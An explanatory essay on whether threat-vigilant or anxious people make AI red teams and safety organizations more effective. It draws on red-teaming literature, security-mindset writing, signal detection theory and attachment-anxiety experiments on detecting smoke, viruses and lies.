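# Anxious and threat-vigilant people in AI red teams and safety organizations

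## Red teams, safety staff and the threat-vigilant disposition

An AI red team is a group that tries to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that someone can fix the fault. Large AI companies keep such teams on staff, and some also bring in outside experts, paid crowdworkers or volunteers. The results depend a good deal on what these people notice and what they think is worth reporting. Some people notice signs of danger sooner than others, or raise the alarm on weaker evidence. It is an open question whether AI companies and testing institutes would be safer if they hired more people like this, gave them authority and weighed their warnings properly. No study appears to have measured anxiety in AI red teamers and linked it to the hazards they find, so much of the relevant evidence comes from psychology experiments unrelated to AI.

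### What an AI red team does

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" to the US military, which assigned some of its own forces to play the enemy in wargames. The colour stood for the Soviet Union, the enemy during the Cold War. Computer security specialists later borrowed the term for people who break into a system on its owner's behalf. With generative AI, it is now used more loosely for getting a model to produce hateful, biased or plainly wrong output before a user does so, on purpose or by accident.

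President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes a typical exercise in which organizers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, ask them to draw out bad behaviour, and then analyse the results to repair the model and test later ones. In practice the testers mostly type prompts or have software do it, and Singh and colleagues think this is too narrow. Military and security red teams also examined the routines of the organization around a system, where many accidents begin.

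*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team tested an image generator for gender bias. The testers wrote prompts about people in everyday scenes without giving anyone's gender, such as a secretary standing and talking to a seated boss. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Because the output varies from run to run, fifty pictures can show a pattern that a single picture of a male boss could not. The testers imagined an average user who wants a picture of an office, rather than a malicious one.

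Any careful person could do that count. Other tests depend more on the tester. In long conversations with a chatbot, the same team played distressed users, such as someone who had lost a loved one or who spoke of self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think only a human can answer some questions, such as "do these outputs make me feel uncomfortable?" If temperament matters anywhere in red teaming, it probably matters here, where the tester's own reaction is part of the measurement.

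A safety organization is a team in an AI company, or an outside institute, that works to find and reduce dangers from AI systems. Some of its staff run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions used to compare many models on harms already described. Its red teamers look for harms that no benchmark covers yet. Other staff write the policies that define what counts as harm, or handle legal compliance. Gillespie and colleagues note that the people who do red teaming may work in any of these departments.

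Red teams usually don't fix the problems they find. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, while the product teams have the resources to fix them. A tester's discovery therefore makes a product safer only if the tester convinces a colleague on another team to act on it.

### Watchfulness and the kinds of anxiety

A threat-vigilant disposition is a lasting tendency to look for signs of danger and to react to weak ones. The definition covers behavior, not feelings, so a cheerful person can have the disposition. It also does not require being good at finding hazards. If it did, the claim that vigilant people find hazards earlier would be true by definition and not worth testing.

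*Facing danger* (Ein-Dor, 2014) describes the "sentinel", the closest match in psychology to the threat-vigilant disposition. A sentinel stays watchful, especially in unfamiliar or ambiguous situations, and reacts quickly and strongly to early, unclear cues. A sentinel also alerts other people, presses harder if they do not respond, and stays close to them while the danger lasts. The watchfulness and quick reactions make up the threat-vigilant disposition. Alerting others and pressing the point would make such a person useful or tiresome to an employer.

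Ein-Dor attributes sentinel behaviour to people high in attachment anxiety, a lasting worry that the people they are close to will reject or abandon them. A recent paper on the subject, *Attachment-related perceptions of life events*, adds a preoccupation with reassurance to the description. On its face, this has little to do with hazards in machines. A man may fear that his wife will leave him and give no thought to the security of a server. The idea that he will also be the first to notice a fire is an empirical claim. Most of the sentinel experiments measured attachment anxiety, which is not the same as worry in general.

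Psychologists divide anxiety in the ordinary sense into state and trait anxiety. State anxiety is how anxious a person is now. *Modeling Trait Anxiety* (Raymond, Steele and Seriès, 2017) illustrates its function with rats. A rat that smells a cat stops what it is doing and assesses the risk, while a rat that sees the cat runs for its burrow or freezes. On this account, anxiety is the response to a danger that may or may not be there. Researchers produce it in human volunteers by warning them that a painful electric shock could come at any moment, though shocks are rare. Volunteers under this threat get better at detecting threats and worse at tasks with emotional distractions. Because the volunteers are healthy and the effect depends on the warning, it is not evidence of a lasting disposition. A red teamer may well be in a similar state just before a product launch, whatever their temperament.

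Trait anxiety is how anxious a person generally is. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, adding up people's ratings of how often they experience each of 20 features of anxious states. Raymond and colleagues stress that people with the same high score may have little else in common, because some may live in more threatening surroundings, some may have a stronger biological tendency to anxiety, and the two can reinforce each other. The researchers suggest that three habits raise the score: generalizing fear too widely, avoiding things too readily and paying too much attention to threats. Only the last of these is vigilance. One employee might score high because she checks every log for trouble and another because he avoids anything that could upset him, so an AI company that recruited with the questionnaire would get both.

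Neuroticism is broader still. *Emotions and mathematics*, a study of anxiety in university students, follows the traditional view that trait anxiety is one component of neuroticism, which it describes as a tendency to have frequent, intense negative emotions and to feel unable to cope. These emotions include sadness, anger, guilt and shame as well as fear, according to the 2026 review *Individual differences in emotional reactivity*. Someone can therefore score high on neuroticism mainly by being angry or ashamed, which has no obvious bearing on spotting a fault in a model.

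An anxiety disorder is a medical diagnosis for anxious states so frequent and intense that they dominate a person's daily life. Before making the diagnosis, doctors typically wait until symptoms have lasted six months and rule out other explanations. High trait anxiety raises the risk of a disorder but is not itself a disorder. A company looking for watchful people does not need to know anyone's diagnosis.

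Unlike all of these, pessimism about AI is a belief. A researcher can be persuaded by an argument that advanced AI will probably end in catastrophe and still be calm at work and slow to react to an odd result. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in the winter of 2022–23, when formal red teams for these models barely existed. One wanted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to stop believing that he could control more powerful AI and so would not "kill everyone". The same participant did not think it mattered if an AI produced racist remarks. Pessimism of this sort seems to direct attention towards certain hazards and away from others, unlike general watchfulness.

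### Thinking like an attacker

Good security specialists can look very much like threat-vigilant people. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) describes opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card to mail in with an address so that the company could send some. His friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier, a security expert, was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone a customer named. He writes that engineers think about how to make things work, whereas people with a security mindset think about how to make them fail. They do this in shops and polling stations as well as at work, and "just can't help it".

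That sounds like temperament, and Schneier suspects that the mindset is much harder to teach than technical knowledge. But his essay also praises a University of Washington course that tried to teach it by having students write security reviews of everyday things. As in the earlier story, fear played no part when one student noticed that a car dealership had handed over her car after a service when she gave only her last name.

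Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023) found in *The security mindset* that the term had no common definition. They interviewed 21 professionals who felt they had such a mindset and distinguished three activities: monitoring for anomalies, investigating them to find the underlying flaw, and evaluating whether the flaw matters in its wider setting. Monitoring is close to threat vigilance. Investigating and evaluating take knowledge and patience, which a vigilant person may lack.

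Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguished ordinary paranoia from the security mindset more sharply in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking each one. A programmer who thinks this way and worries that someone will steal the file of users' passwords hides the file in a special part of the disk, encrypts it, and hides the key somewhere else. A programmer with the security mindset looks for a design that stays secure even if someone reads the file. The solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password. The computer can check a typed password against the hash but cannot turn the hash back into the password, so a thief who reads the file still has nothing to log in with.

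A programmer who worries more is likely to hide more keys rather than think of hashing the passwords. Extra keys add little, because an attacker who has found two hidden keys has probably found a way to read the whole disk. In the dialogue, programmers with ordinary paranoia don't relax sooner than more skilled ones, and they keep thinking up new tests in the shower. This argument rests on an invented conversation, not on data. Still, the password example makes it plausible that the most valuable part of security work is a skill that vigilance alone would not supply.

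Two imaginary employees help distinguish the security mindset, threat vigilance and anxiety. The first is a calm security expert who finds every flaw. She works through a system's assumptions one at a time and reports a problem only once she can reproduce it. She has the security mindset but is not threat-vigilant, because she waits for strong evidence. Every red team would still want her. If she also could not leave a faint anomaly alone, she would be threat-vigilant without being anxious. Real testers may often resemble her more than the stereotypical worrier. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed attacked models simply for fun, although many also mentioned concern about harm. The interviewers asked about motives and did not measure anxiety.

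A worried employee may lie awake before every release and still find no flaws. If his worry makes him avoid the system, or if it is mostly about his job, he has high trait anxiety but no particular vigilance towards hazards. If he reads the logs each night and reports every oddity, but they all turn out to be harmless, he is threat-vigilant but bad at detecting hazards. He has a low threshold, meaning that he needs little evidence before he raises the alarm, and poor sensitivity, meaning that he cannot tell hazards from harmless cases. Alternatively, his record may be empty because his colleagues never looked into what he reported.

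### Cognitive and demographic diversity

One could accept all of this and still argue that a team should include a few worriers because a mixed team misses less. This is an argument for cognitive diversity, which means differences in how team members notice, interpret and judge things. Demographic diversity refers instead to characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity.

Gillespie and colleagues focus mostly on people's backgrounds. Social media companies first relied on their own engineers to judge which content was harmful, who often underestimated the harm to women and to marginalized racial and ethnic groups. AI red teams drawn from the same offices could repeat the mistake. A public exercise at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, with more than 2,000 volunteers, showed that organizers can assemble a much wider range of people. The reasoning is that people who have lived with a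 kind of harm will recognize it, so demographic diversity also brings cognitive diversity.

Demographic diversity in a red team may often bring diversity of approach, but a team can have one without the other. Five testers from five countries who took the same security course and share the same easygoing temperament may all look for the same flaws. The group that Inie and colleagues interviewed was nearly all male, but it included an artist, a game designer, a professional penetration tester and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

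Ein-Dor argues for groups that mix people of different dispositions. In this theory, anxious people notice threats early, people who avoid closeness act fast to save themselves and so show others the way out, and secure people organize the common effort. Each type makes up for the others' weaknesses. Anxious people, for example, tend to contribute less to ordinary teamwork and do poorer work in it, according to Ein-Dor. The theory does not depend on age, sex or ethnicity, so an organization could be demographically very diverse and still have none of this mixture.

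### The argument in four premises

The case for hiring threat-vigilant people and acting on their warnings needs four claims to be true:

1. Threat-vigilant people detect hazards earlier than their colleagues do.
2. Other people dismiss their warnings more often than the warnings deserve.
3. Organizations can correct this.
4. The correction costs less in noise and burnout than it gains in safety.

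Ein-Dor asserts that some people detect threats both faster and more accurately than others. Only the accuracy would clearly make them better judges of danger, because someone who raises the alarm at everything will also be first to raise it at the real hazards. Speed without accuracy is still useful where a false alarm does little harm and a missed hazard does great harm. That may be true of some AI hazards, but it would need to be shown case by case.

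Dismissal means giving a warning less weight than its evidence deserves. A manager who gives little weight to someone's tenth report after the first nine came to nothing may be reasoning well. The number of ignored warnings is therefore weak evidence of dismissal. A fair test has to compare the weight listeners gave each warning with the strength of the evidence they had when they heard it.

Organizations can try to correct the problem by recruiting differently, weighing reports differently, or giving somebody the power to halt a release. Whether they succeed depends on which of these they change. If one team finds the faults and another has to repair them, recruiting more watchful testers might only lengthen the queue of reports.

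Noise is staff time spent on warnings that lead nowhere. Burnout harms the people who do the watching, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* treats red teamers' mental health as a workplace safety issue in its own right. Both problems occur every week. The benefit of vigilance is much harder to see because it consists of accidents that don't happen, but a fair comparison still has to include a numerical estimate of it.

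Some of the four claims could be true while others are false. If threat-vigilant people detect threats no earlier than anyone else, companies have no special reason to recruit them, though they would still be wrong to undervalue good evidence because an anxious person brought it. If threat-vigilant people do detect threats earlier and nobody dismisses them, hiring them is enough. But if they are early only because they react to weaker evidence, their warnings would be wrong more often and their colleagues would have better grounds for discounting them. The evidence for the claim about detection would then weaken the claim about dismissal.

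## Seeing danger better or raising the alarm sooner

A reviewer who catches more hazards than a colleague may be better at seeing danger, or may need less evidence before raising the alarm. Psychologists separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty. It grew out of nineteenth-century experiments on perception, in which people judged, for example, which of two small weights felt heavier. Doctors now use it to assess diagnostic tests, and engineers to assess machine-learning classifiers.

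### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose a reviewer reads records of an AI model's behaviour and flags the ones they judge hazardous. Flagging a hazardous record is a hit, and failing to flag one is a miss. Flagging a harmless record is a false alarm, and leaving one unflagged is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of hazardous records that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless records that the reviewer flags. These two rates determine the rates of misses and correct rejections. For example, a reviewer who flags 60% of the hazardous records misses the other 40%.

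The theory assumes that each record arouses some suspicion. Hazardous records arouse more on average, but the amount varies, so some harmless records look worse than some hazardous ones. On a graph, the suspicion levels for the two kinds of record form overlapping bell curves. The reviewer gives a warning whenever suspicion passes a threshold. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, stresses that errors on this account are not guesses, because a harmless record that was flagged really did look dangerous to the reviewer.

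Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The position of the threshold, written c, is its distance from the point midway between the peaks. Both can be worked out from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. A negative c means a low threshold.

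Suppose a calm reviewer flags 60% of hazards and 11% of harmless records, while a vigilant reviewer flags 89% of hazards and 40% of harmless records. The calm reviewer's z-values are about 0.25 and −1.25, which gives d′ = 1.5 and c = +0.5. The vigilant reviewer's are about 1.25 and −0.25, which gives the same d′ but c = −0.5. The vigilant reviewer catches more hazards but is no better at telling them from harmless records. An expert with d′ = 2.5 and a threshold at the midpoint would have the vigilant reviewer's hit rate and the calm reviewer's false-alarm rate.

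If all three read the same 1,000 records, of which 10 are hazardous, they can expect these results:

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1.5 | +0.5 | 6 | 4 | 105 | 885 |
| Vigilant | 1.5 | −0.5 | 9 | 1 | 397 | 593 |
| Expert | 2.5 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 105 | 885 |

A manager who counted only hits would rate the vigilant reviewer as highly as the expert. If the manager went by the percentage of correct answers instead, they would prefer the calm reviewer (89%) to the vigilant one (60%), and would rate someone who never flagged anything highest (99%). Wixted warns against this measure because it mixes sensitivity with the placement of the threshold.

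### The best threshold

The vigilant reviewer catches about 3 more hazards than the calm one and raises about 293 more false alarms, or 99 for each extra hazard. The lower threshold is therefore worthwhile only if missing a hazard is worse than raising 99 false alarms. If an engineer needs an hour to check each one, that means worse than losing 99 hours of work. Missing a fault that makes a model leak medical records is probably worse than that, but missing one that makes it occasionally rude probably isn't.

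The break-even figure depends on the base rate of hazards. It is 99 here because there are 990 harmless records and 10 hazardous ones. It would drop to 9 if 100 of the 1,000 records were hazardous, and rise to 999 if only one were.

There is a general rule for the best threshold. Once a reviewer has seen the evidence, the expected cost of raising the alarm is the cost of a false alarm times the probability that the case is harmless. The expected cost of silence is the cost of a miss times the probability that the case is a hazard. The reviewer should raise the alarm when silence has the higher expected cost. By Bayes' rule, that is whenever

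P(evidence | hazard) / P(evidence | harmless) > [P(harmless) / P(hazard)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the hazard were real than if it were not. Each cost on the right is the difference in payoff between the error and the correct response to the same case. When the costs are equal and hazards are as common as harmless cases, the right side is 1, and the reviewer should choose whichever explanation fits the evidence better.

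The rule uses the likelihood ratio at each reviewer's threshold, which is e raised to the power d′ × c for two bell curves of the same width. With one hazard in every hundred records, the calm reviewer's threshold is ideal when a miss is about 47 times as bad as a false alarm, and the vigilant reviewer's is ideal when a miss is about 210 times as bad. When a miss is exactly 99 times as bad, the two do equally well, and a colleague with the same sensitivity and a threshold midway between theirs would do better than either.

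All this assumes that someone checks every alarm, that the last check takes no more effort than the first, and that reviewers can set their thresholds where the formula says. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, cite experiments in which people did not easily adjust their thresholds to the payoffs. Thresholds can also shift for other reasons. In an experiment with 60 people, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) found that people falsely told they were doing badly raised more false alarms than a control group, though their sensitivity did not differ significantly. A reviewer's low threshold can therefore result from a supervisor's recent feedback.

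### Smoke detectors, lions and snakes

*Adaptive function and correlates of anxiety during a pandemic* (2021) describes people prone to anxiety as having a lower threshold for accepting that a threat is present. Two evolutionary theories offer possible reasons why a low threshold can be useful.

People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast because they want it to go off in every real fire. In *The smoke detector principle*, Randolph Nesse (2018) applies this reasoning to the body's defences, including anxiety, pain and cough. In his example, someone hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%.

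Nesse concludes that 99% of the responses will be false alarms and that this is normal. That figure applies only to the faintest noise worth running from. Louder noises are more likely to be lions, so the share of false alarms over a lifetime of running would be lower. But someone with a perfectly placed threshold could still have a long record of false alarms.

The principle covers the special case in which responding takes little effort, the danger is uncertain and missing it would do great harm. The response also has to work. If running prevented only a tenth of the expected harm, the chance of a lion would have to be above 10% before running was worth the calories. Red teamers depend on other teams for repairs, so the calculation should also include the chance that someone will act on a warning. Nesse adds that better information reduces false alarms without any loss of safety. For the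 reviewers, that would mean raising d′, their ability to tell real dangers from harmless cases, which would ease the trade-off between misses and false alarms when setting a threshold.

Error management theory extends the argument from bodily defences to beliefs. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) proposes that where one kind of error repeatedly did more harm than the other during human evolution, natural selection favoured a bias towards the less harmful error. Suppose an animal lives among nine sticks for every snake. If mistaking a snake for a stick is 50 times as harmful as fleeing from a stick, the best threshold for fleeing is a likelihood ratio of 9/50, or 0.18. The animal should then flee even when the evidence fits a stick five times better than a snake. But if the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 9, and the animal should flee only when the evidence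 fits a snake more than nine times better than a stick. The theory therefore favours vigilance only for some combinations of rarity and harm.

People judge that a sound growing louder is approaching faster than a matched fading sound is receding, which would give them extra time to get out of the way. But vigilance can also produce false alarms. In an experiment that Haselton and Nettle describe, people watched a frightening film clip and then looked at photographs of neutral faces that supposedly concealed an emotion. The participants, most of them White, saw more anger in men's faces after the frightening clip, especially in the faces of Black and Arab men.

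Haselton and Nettle also think that these biases are specific to particular dangers. People are quicker to fear snakes and spiders than electrical outlets, although outlets are now much more dangerous to most people. So even if evolution gave people a well-placed threshold for alarm about snakes, there is little reason to expect it to suit server logs.

Cautious behaviour does not prove that a person's beliefs are distorted. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) argue that supporters of error management theory often infer distorted beliefs from cautious behaviour too quickly. A person may act cautiously because they overestimate the chance of danger, or because they estimate it correctly and think a miss would be very bad. The vigilant reviewer might agree with the calm one that a record has a 2% chance of being hazardous and still flag it. They would then disagree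 about how bad a miss is, and perceiving the danger more accurately would not settle the disagreement.

The smoke detector principle also doesn't explain why some people are so much more anxious than others. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2016) offers an explanation based on learning, using a model of foxes that dig up burrows. A burrow holds either a rabbit, which the fox eats, or a badger, which hurts it. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in good environments and three quarters in bad ones, and each fox has to learn from experience which kind it lives in. A fox that meets several badgers early on stops digging, and so stops learning. If it lives in a good environment, it never finds out that most burrows there hold rabbits.

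After 20 chances to dig, 11.1% of foxes in good environments wrongly believed that theirs was probably bad. Only 0.2% of foxes in bad environments made the opposite mistake, because an overconfident fox keeps digging and soon meets more badgers. Every fox in the model learns optimally. If people learn similarly, some may have low thresholds because of early bad luck rather than any special knowledge of danger. A tester would have a chance to correct this only if he investigated what worries him.

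The standard formula also treats each decision in isolation. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, modelled an animal that repeatedly chooses between feeding and fleeing. It uses one unit of energy at each step and gains two if it feeds. It dies if it runs out of energy or feeds while a predator is present. In the model, the animal should flee less readily when predators are more common, which is the opposite of the standard formula's prediction. An animal that flees at every possible sign of a predator will starve, or will have to take bigger risks later when it is hungry.

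This reversal depends on the danger lasting and on each flight using up reserves. When danger is likely to pass soon, waiting makes sense again. A safety team with a fixed number of staff hours could face a problem similar to a foraging animal's. If nearly every model it tests has something suspicious about it, the team can't investigate every faint sign, even though hazards are common.

### What "earlier" can mean

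So far each reviewer has judged a finished record. In practice, evidence often arrives bit by bit, and the claim is that vigilant people warn earlier. A simple example shows why an early warning is hard to interpret.

Suppose two reviewers see the same clues, one a day, and read them equally well. Each keeps a running score, adding a point for a suspicious clue and subtracting one for a reassuring clue. Clues look suspicious 60% of the time when the hazard is real and 40% of the time when there is no hazard. The vigilant reviewer raises the alarm at 3 points and the calm one at 6. When the hazard is real, the vigilant reviewer takes 15 days on average to raise the alarm and the calm one 30.

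The vigilant reviewer also raises more false alarms. If both reviewers keep watching indefinitely, the vigilant one will eventually raise an alarm in about 30% of harmless cases, compared with about 9% for the calm one, because a run of three misleading clues is much more likely than a score of six.

An expert might also wait for 6 points but read the clues better, so that 70% look suspicious when the hazard is real and 30% when it is not. This expert takes 15 days on average, the same as the vigilant reviewer, but raises a false alarm in only about 0.6% of harmless cases. Someone who recorded only the dates of correct warnings could not tell the expert from the vigilant reviewer.

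Even so, if the company plans to release the model in three weeks, the calm reviewer's warning will often come too late to stop it. A company might reasonably accept many false alarms in exchange for those two weeks.

Psychologists use a more refined version of this running score, called the drift-diffusion model. Raymond and colleagues explain that it separates the drift rate, which is how quickly evidence builds up towards a decision, from the decision threshold, which is how much evidence the decision requires. Researchers need response times for both correct and incorrect answers over many trials to estimate the two. A difference in speed alone does not show which one has changed. The model is usually applied to choices that people make in under two or three seconds, so applying it to weeks of log-reading goes far beyond its usual use.

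### What a study must measure

To show that vigilant people see danger better, a study has to test them on harmless cases as well as hazards. Wixted gives the example of a memory test in which someone studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says "yes" to each. The person may have an excellent memory or may say "yes" to every face, and only a test that includes new faces can show which. A red team that counts only the real faults each member found has the same problem, because a high count may reflect skill or a readiness to report almost anything. Lozano (2021), in *Anxious to Detect Deceit*, tested people on both lies and truths and found that attachment anxiety went with a greater readiness to call something a lie, not with a better ability to tell lies from truths.

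The test also has to be hard enough to produce some false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain why this matters in experiments where people monitor a display for rare targets and gradually detect fewer of them. False alarms should rise if people are becoming less sensitive, and fall if they are becoming more reluctant to report a target. But if there were almost no false alarms to begin with, a fall would be hard to detect, making the two explanations hard to distinguish. With only ten hazards, the difference between six hits and nine could easily be luck, so an experiment may also need far more hazards than a reviewer would meet in ordinary work.

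Asking reviewers for degrees of confidence helps because rating each record from "definitely harmless" to "definitely hazardous" in effect applies several thresholds at once. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The calm and vigilant reviewers would lie at different points on one curve, and the expert would be on a higher one. The area under the curve measures discrimination regardless of where a person sets the threshold.

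Another method removes the threshold. The reviewer sees two records side by side, one hazardous and one harmless, and has to pick the hazardous one. Under the assumptions used above, the calm and vigilant reviewers would both be right about 86% of the time, and the expert about 96%. If threat-vigilant people see danger better, they should score higher than their colleagues on this test, where being quick to say "hazard" gives no advantage.

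To test whether vigilant people raise the alarm sooner, researchers would have to present clues gradually and record the timing of both false alarms and correct warnings. Skinner and Giesbrecht note that signal detection theory has no clear interpretation of response times, so its sensitivity measure, d′, would not be enough on its own. The claim would be supported only if vigilant people warned of real hazards sooner than their colleagues did, without raising more false alarms.

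An AI company could try this by planting known faults in some of a model's logs and giving the same logs to reviewers whose vigilance it had already measured. The logs without planted faults might contain real ones that nobody knew about, so someone would have to investigate every alarm about those logs before counting it as false.

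## Do anxious people detect threats earlier?

Most of the evidence that anxious people notice danger sooner comes from the psychologist Tsachi Ein-Dor and colleagues, who proposed social defense theory in 2010. The theory tries to explain why insecurity in close relationships is so common. Psychologists had long thought that people do best when they are secure, meaning that they trust others and expect help when they need it. Yet Ein-Dor points to numerous studies in which almost half of people are insecure, with high attachment anxiety or high avoidance (distrusting closeness and relying on themselves). If insecurity only did harm, natural selection should have made it rarer.

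According to the theory, insecure people are useful in an emergency. Anxious people act as sentinels for the group, while secure people can be slow to see that anything is wrong. As evidence about secure people, Ein-Dor cites an analysis of police reports on a 1973 fire at a resort on the Isle of Man. People who were close to family members tended not to react to early signs such as noises and shouts, but did react when they saw smoke, flames or people running with fire extinguishers. But police reports are a poor guide to attachment style, and some of the people there with their families may have been anxious.

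The evolutionary part of the theory is hard to test. Lozano notes that researchers have yet to measure whether insecure people have more surviving children than secure people do. An AI company can ignore that question, because anxious people could be good at noticing danger whatever the reason. The relevant claim for a red team is that individuals high in attachment anxiety detect threats sooner and more accurately than others.

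### Smoke and a computer virus

*Attachment Insecurities and the Processing of Threat-Related Information* (Ein-Dor, Mikulincer and Shaver, 2011) reported six early studies of what anxious people have on their minds. When asked to write a story about a frightening picture, people with higher attachment anxiety wrote more about noticing danger and warning others. They also drew more conclusions about a fictional character who behaved like a sentinel. Danger evidently comes to mind easily for these people, but that does not mean they are good at detecting it.

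In the best-known test, researchers left students in groups of three in a room where a computer seemed to be malfunctioning. A concealed machine then simulated a fire with harmless smoke, according to Live Science's *Being Bad at Relationships Is Good for Survival*. Groups with higher attachment anxiety noticed the smoke sooner, by 11.5 seconds for each extra point of anxiety, according to Ein-Dor. The most anxious member of a group was also the one who detected the smoke more often than the one-third of the time expected by chance.

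In a real fire, 11.5 seconds could matter. But every room contained smoke, so the anxious students may have had a lower threshold for raising the alarm. A fairer version would have also put other groups in a room with a noisy computer and no smoke, and counted how often the anxious members raised the alarm. Observers can also time only when people react to smoke, not when they notice it. A calm student may see a wisp of smoke, assume that somebody is dealing with it and stay seated.

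*Scared saviors* (Ein-Dor and Tal, 2012) examined what people do once a danger is obvious. Eighty undergraduates were told they would be rating paintings on a laboratory computer. After the third painting, an error message appeared and a virus seemed to wipe the hard drive. The experimenter, a trained actress, acted horrified and sent the student for help. *The advantage of having an anxiously attached person on your team* (Jarrett, 2012) describes the four obstacles that followed: a stranger in the corridor wanted a survey filled in, an administrator asked for some photocopying, a sign on a door told visitors to wait, and a student dropped a load of papers. Students with higher attachment anxiety more often refused the survey and the photocopying, looked for help elsewhere instead of waiting, and left the papers where they were.

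Everyone in this experiment learned of the virus at the same moment, so the experiment doesn't show who detects threats first. It does suggest that anxious people are harder to deter from delivering a warning, which a safety team might value nearly as much. But the students thought they had set off the virus themselves, and a person who worries about rejection has a strong reason to put such a mistake right quickly. A red teamer who finds a fault in another team's model didn't cause it, and so may not have the same motive to report it.

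Neuroticism did not predict which students went straight for help, and the link with attachment anxiety remained after Ein-Dor and Tal controlled for neuroticism. General nervousness alone therefore does not explain why some students hurried past the photocopier.

A later paper by the same group, *Effective Disengagement*, is more relevant to a busy tester. Ein-Dor, Perry-Paldi and colleagues argue that people think they would respond well to a threat but find it hard to drop what they are doing, and that this is especially true of secure people. One of their studies examined how 290 people reacted to threat scenarios. A red teamer working through a list of prompts about gender bias might have the same difficulty if the model did something alarming that was not on the list. Still, reacting to a scenario is much easier than abandoning real work with a deadline.

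### Lies, bluffs and guns

Detecting lies is a better test than detecting smoke, because researchers can include honest statements and count false accusations. Ein-Dor and Perry published the first such studies of attachment anxiety in 2013. Ein-Dor and other colleagues used a card game in 2017, Wu and colleagues tested Chinese students in 2018, and Lozano, who describes all these studies, ran a larger one in 2021.

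| Study | People | Task | Result for people higher in attachment anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ein-Dor and Perry, acted scenes | 202 | 7 videos, 3 with lies | Caught more lies, no different on truths |
| Ein-Dor and Perry, personal stories | 58 | 10 videos, 6 with lies | Caught more lies, no different on truths, no faster |
| Ein-Dor and colleagues, card game | 68 | Calling other players' bluffs | More correct challenges after subtracting wrong ones |
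| Wu and colleagues | 173 | 10 recordings, 5 with lies | Less accurate when accuracy earned more money |
| Lozano | 254 | 20 videos, 10 with lies | No more accurate, called more speakers liars |

In the 2013 studies, the anxious participants caught more lies, apparently without accusing more honest people. This appears to be a gain in sensitivity. Lozano objects that anyone who can tell lies from truths should also do better on the truths, but that isn't quite right, because a person with better judgement can catch more lies while making as many false accusations as before. In the earlier example, the expert reviewer likewise caught more hazards than the calm one with the same number of false alarms.

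A more serious problem is that each participant saw only four honest speakers. In Lozano's study, the more anxious participants wrongly called honest speakers liars about six percentage points more often than the less anxious ones. Over four videos, that is about one extra false accusation for every four people. Studies of 202 and 58 people could easily miss a difference that small, so the 2013 results do not rule out a lower threshold.

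The videos in the larger of the two studies were also rather artificial. Professional actresses performed conversations that contained subtle clues to whether the speaker was honest, so participants could succeed by spotting the clues. The smaller study removed such clues. Its honest speakers described something that had happened to them, and its liars told a research team member's story as their own. This study also timed the answers, and anxious participants identified lies no faster than the others, even if they may have been better at it.

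Ein-Dor also reports that semi-professional poker players with higher attachment anxiety won more money in a tournament, and relates this to an ability to call opponents' bluffs. But the study had only 35 participants, and the anxious players may have won by bluffing well rather than by catching bluffs. There is some reason to suspect this, because anxious players in the card game that involved cheating were better both at catching others and at cheating without getting caught.

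The game was Bullshit, in which players put cards face down, announce what they are and may lie. A player who doubts the announcement can challenge it. If the announcement was false, the liar picks up the whole pile; otherwise the challenger does. Research assistants sat behind the players, where they could see the cards, and counted correct and incorrect challenges. The researchers subtracted the incorrect challenges from the correct ones to get a score for detecting cheats.

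Counting false alarms improved on the smoke experiment, but the score still mixes sensitivity with threshold. Suppose a player's opponents make 30 plays, 20 of them dishonest. Someone who challenges half of the plays at random can expect 10 correct challenges and 5 incorrect ones, for a score of 5. Someone who challenges every play gets 20 right and 10 wrong, for a score of 10, without being any better at spotting a lie. If only 10 of the plays were dishonest, challenging more often would lower the score. Lozano points out that the researchers did not account for the lies each player let pass, which they would have needed to calculate d′.

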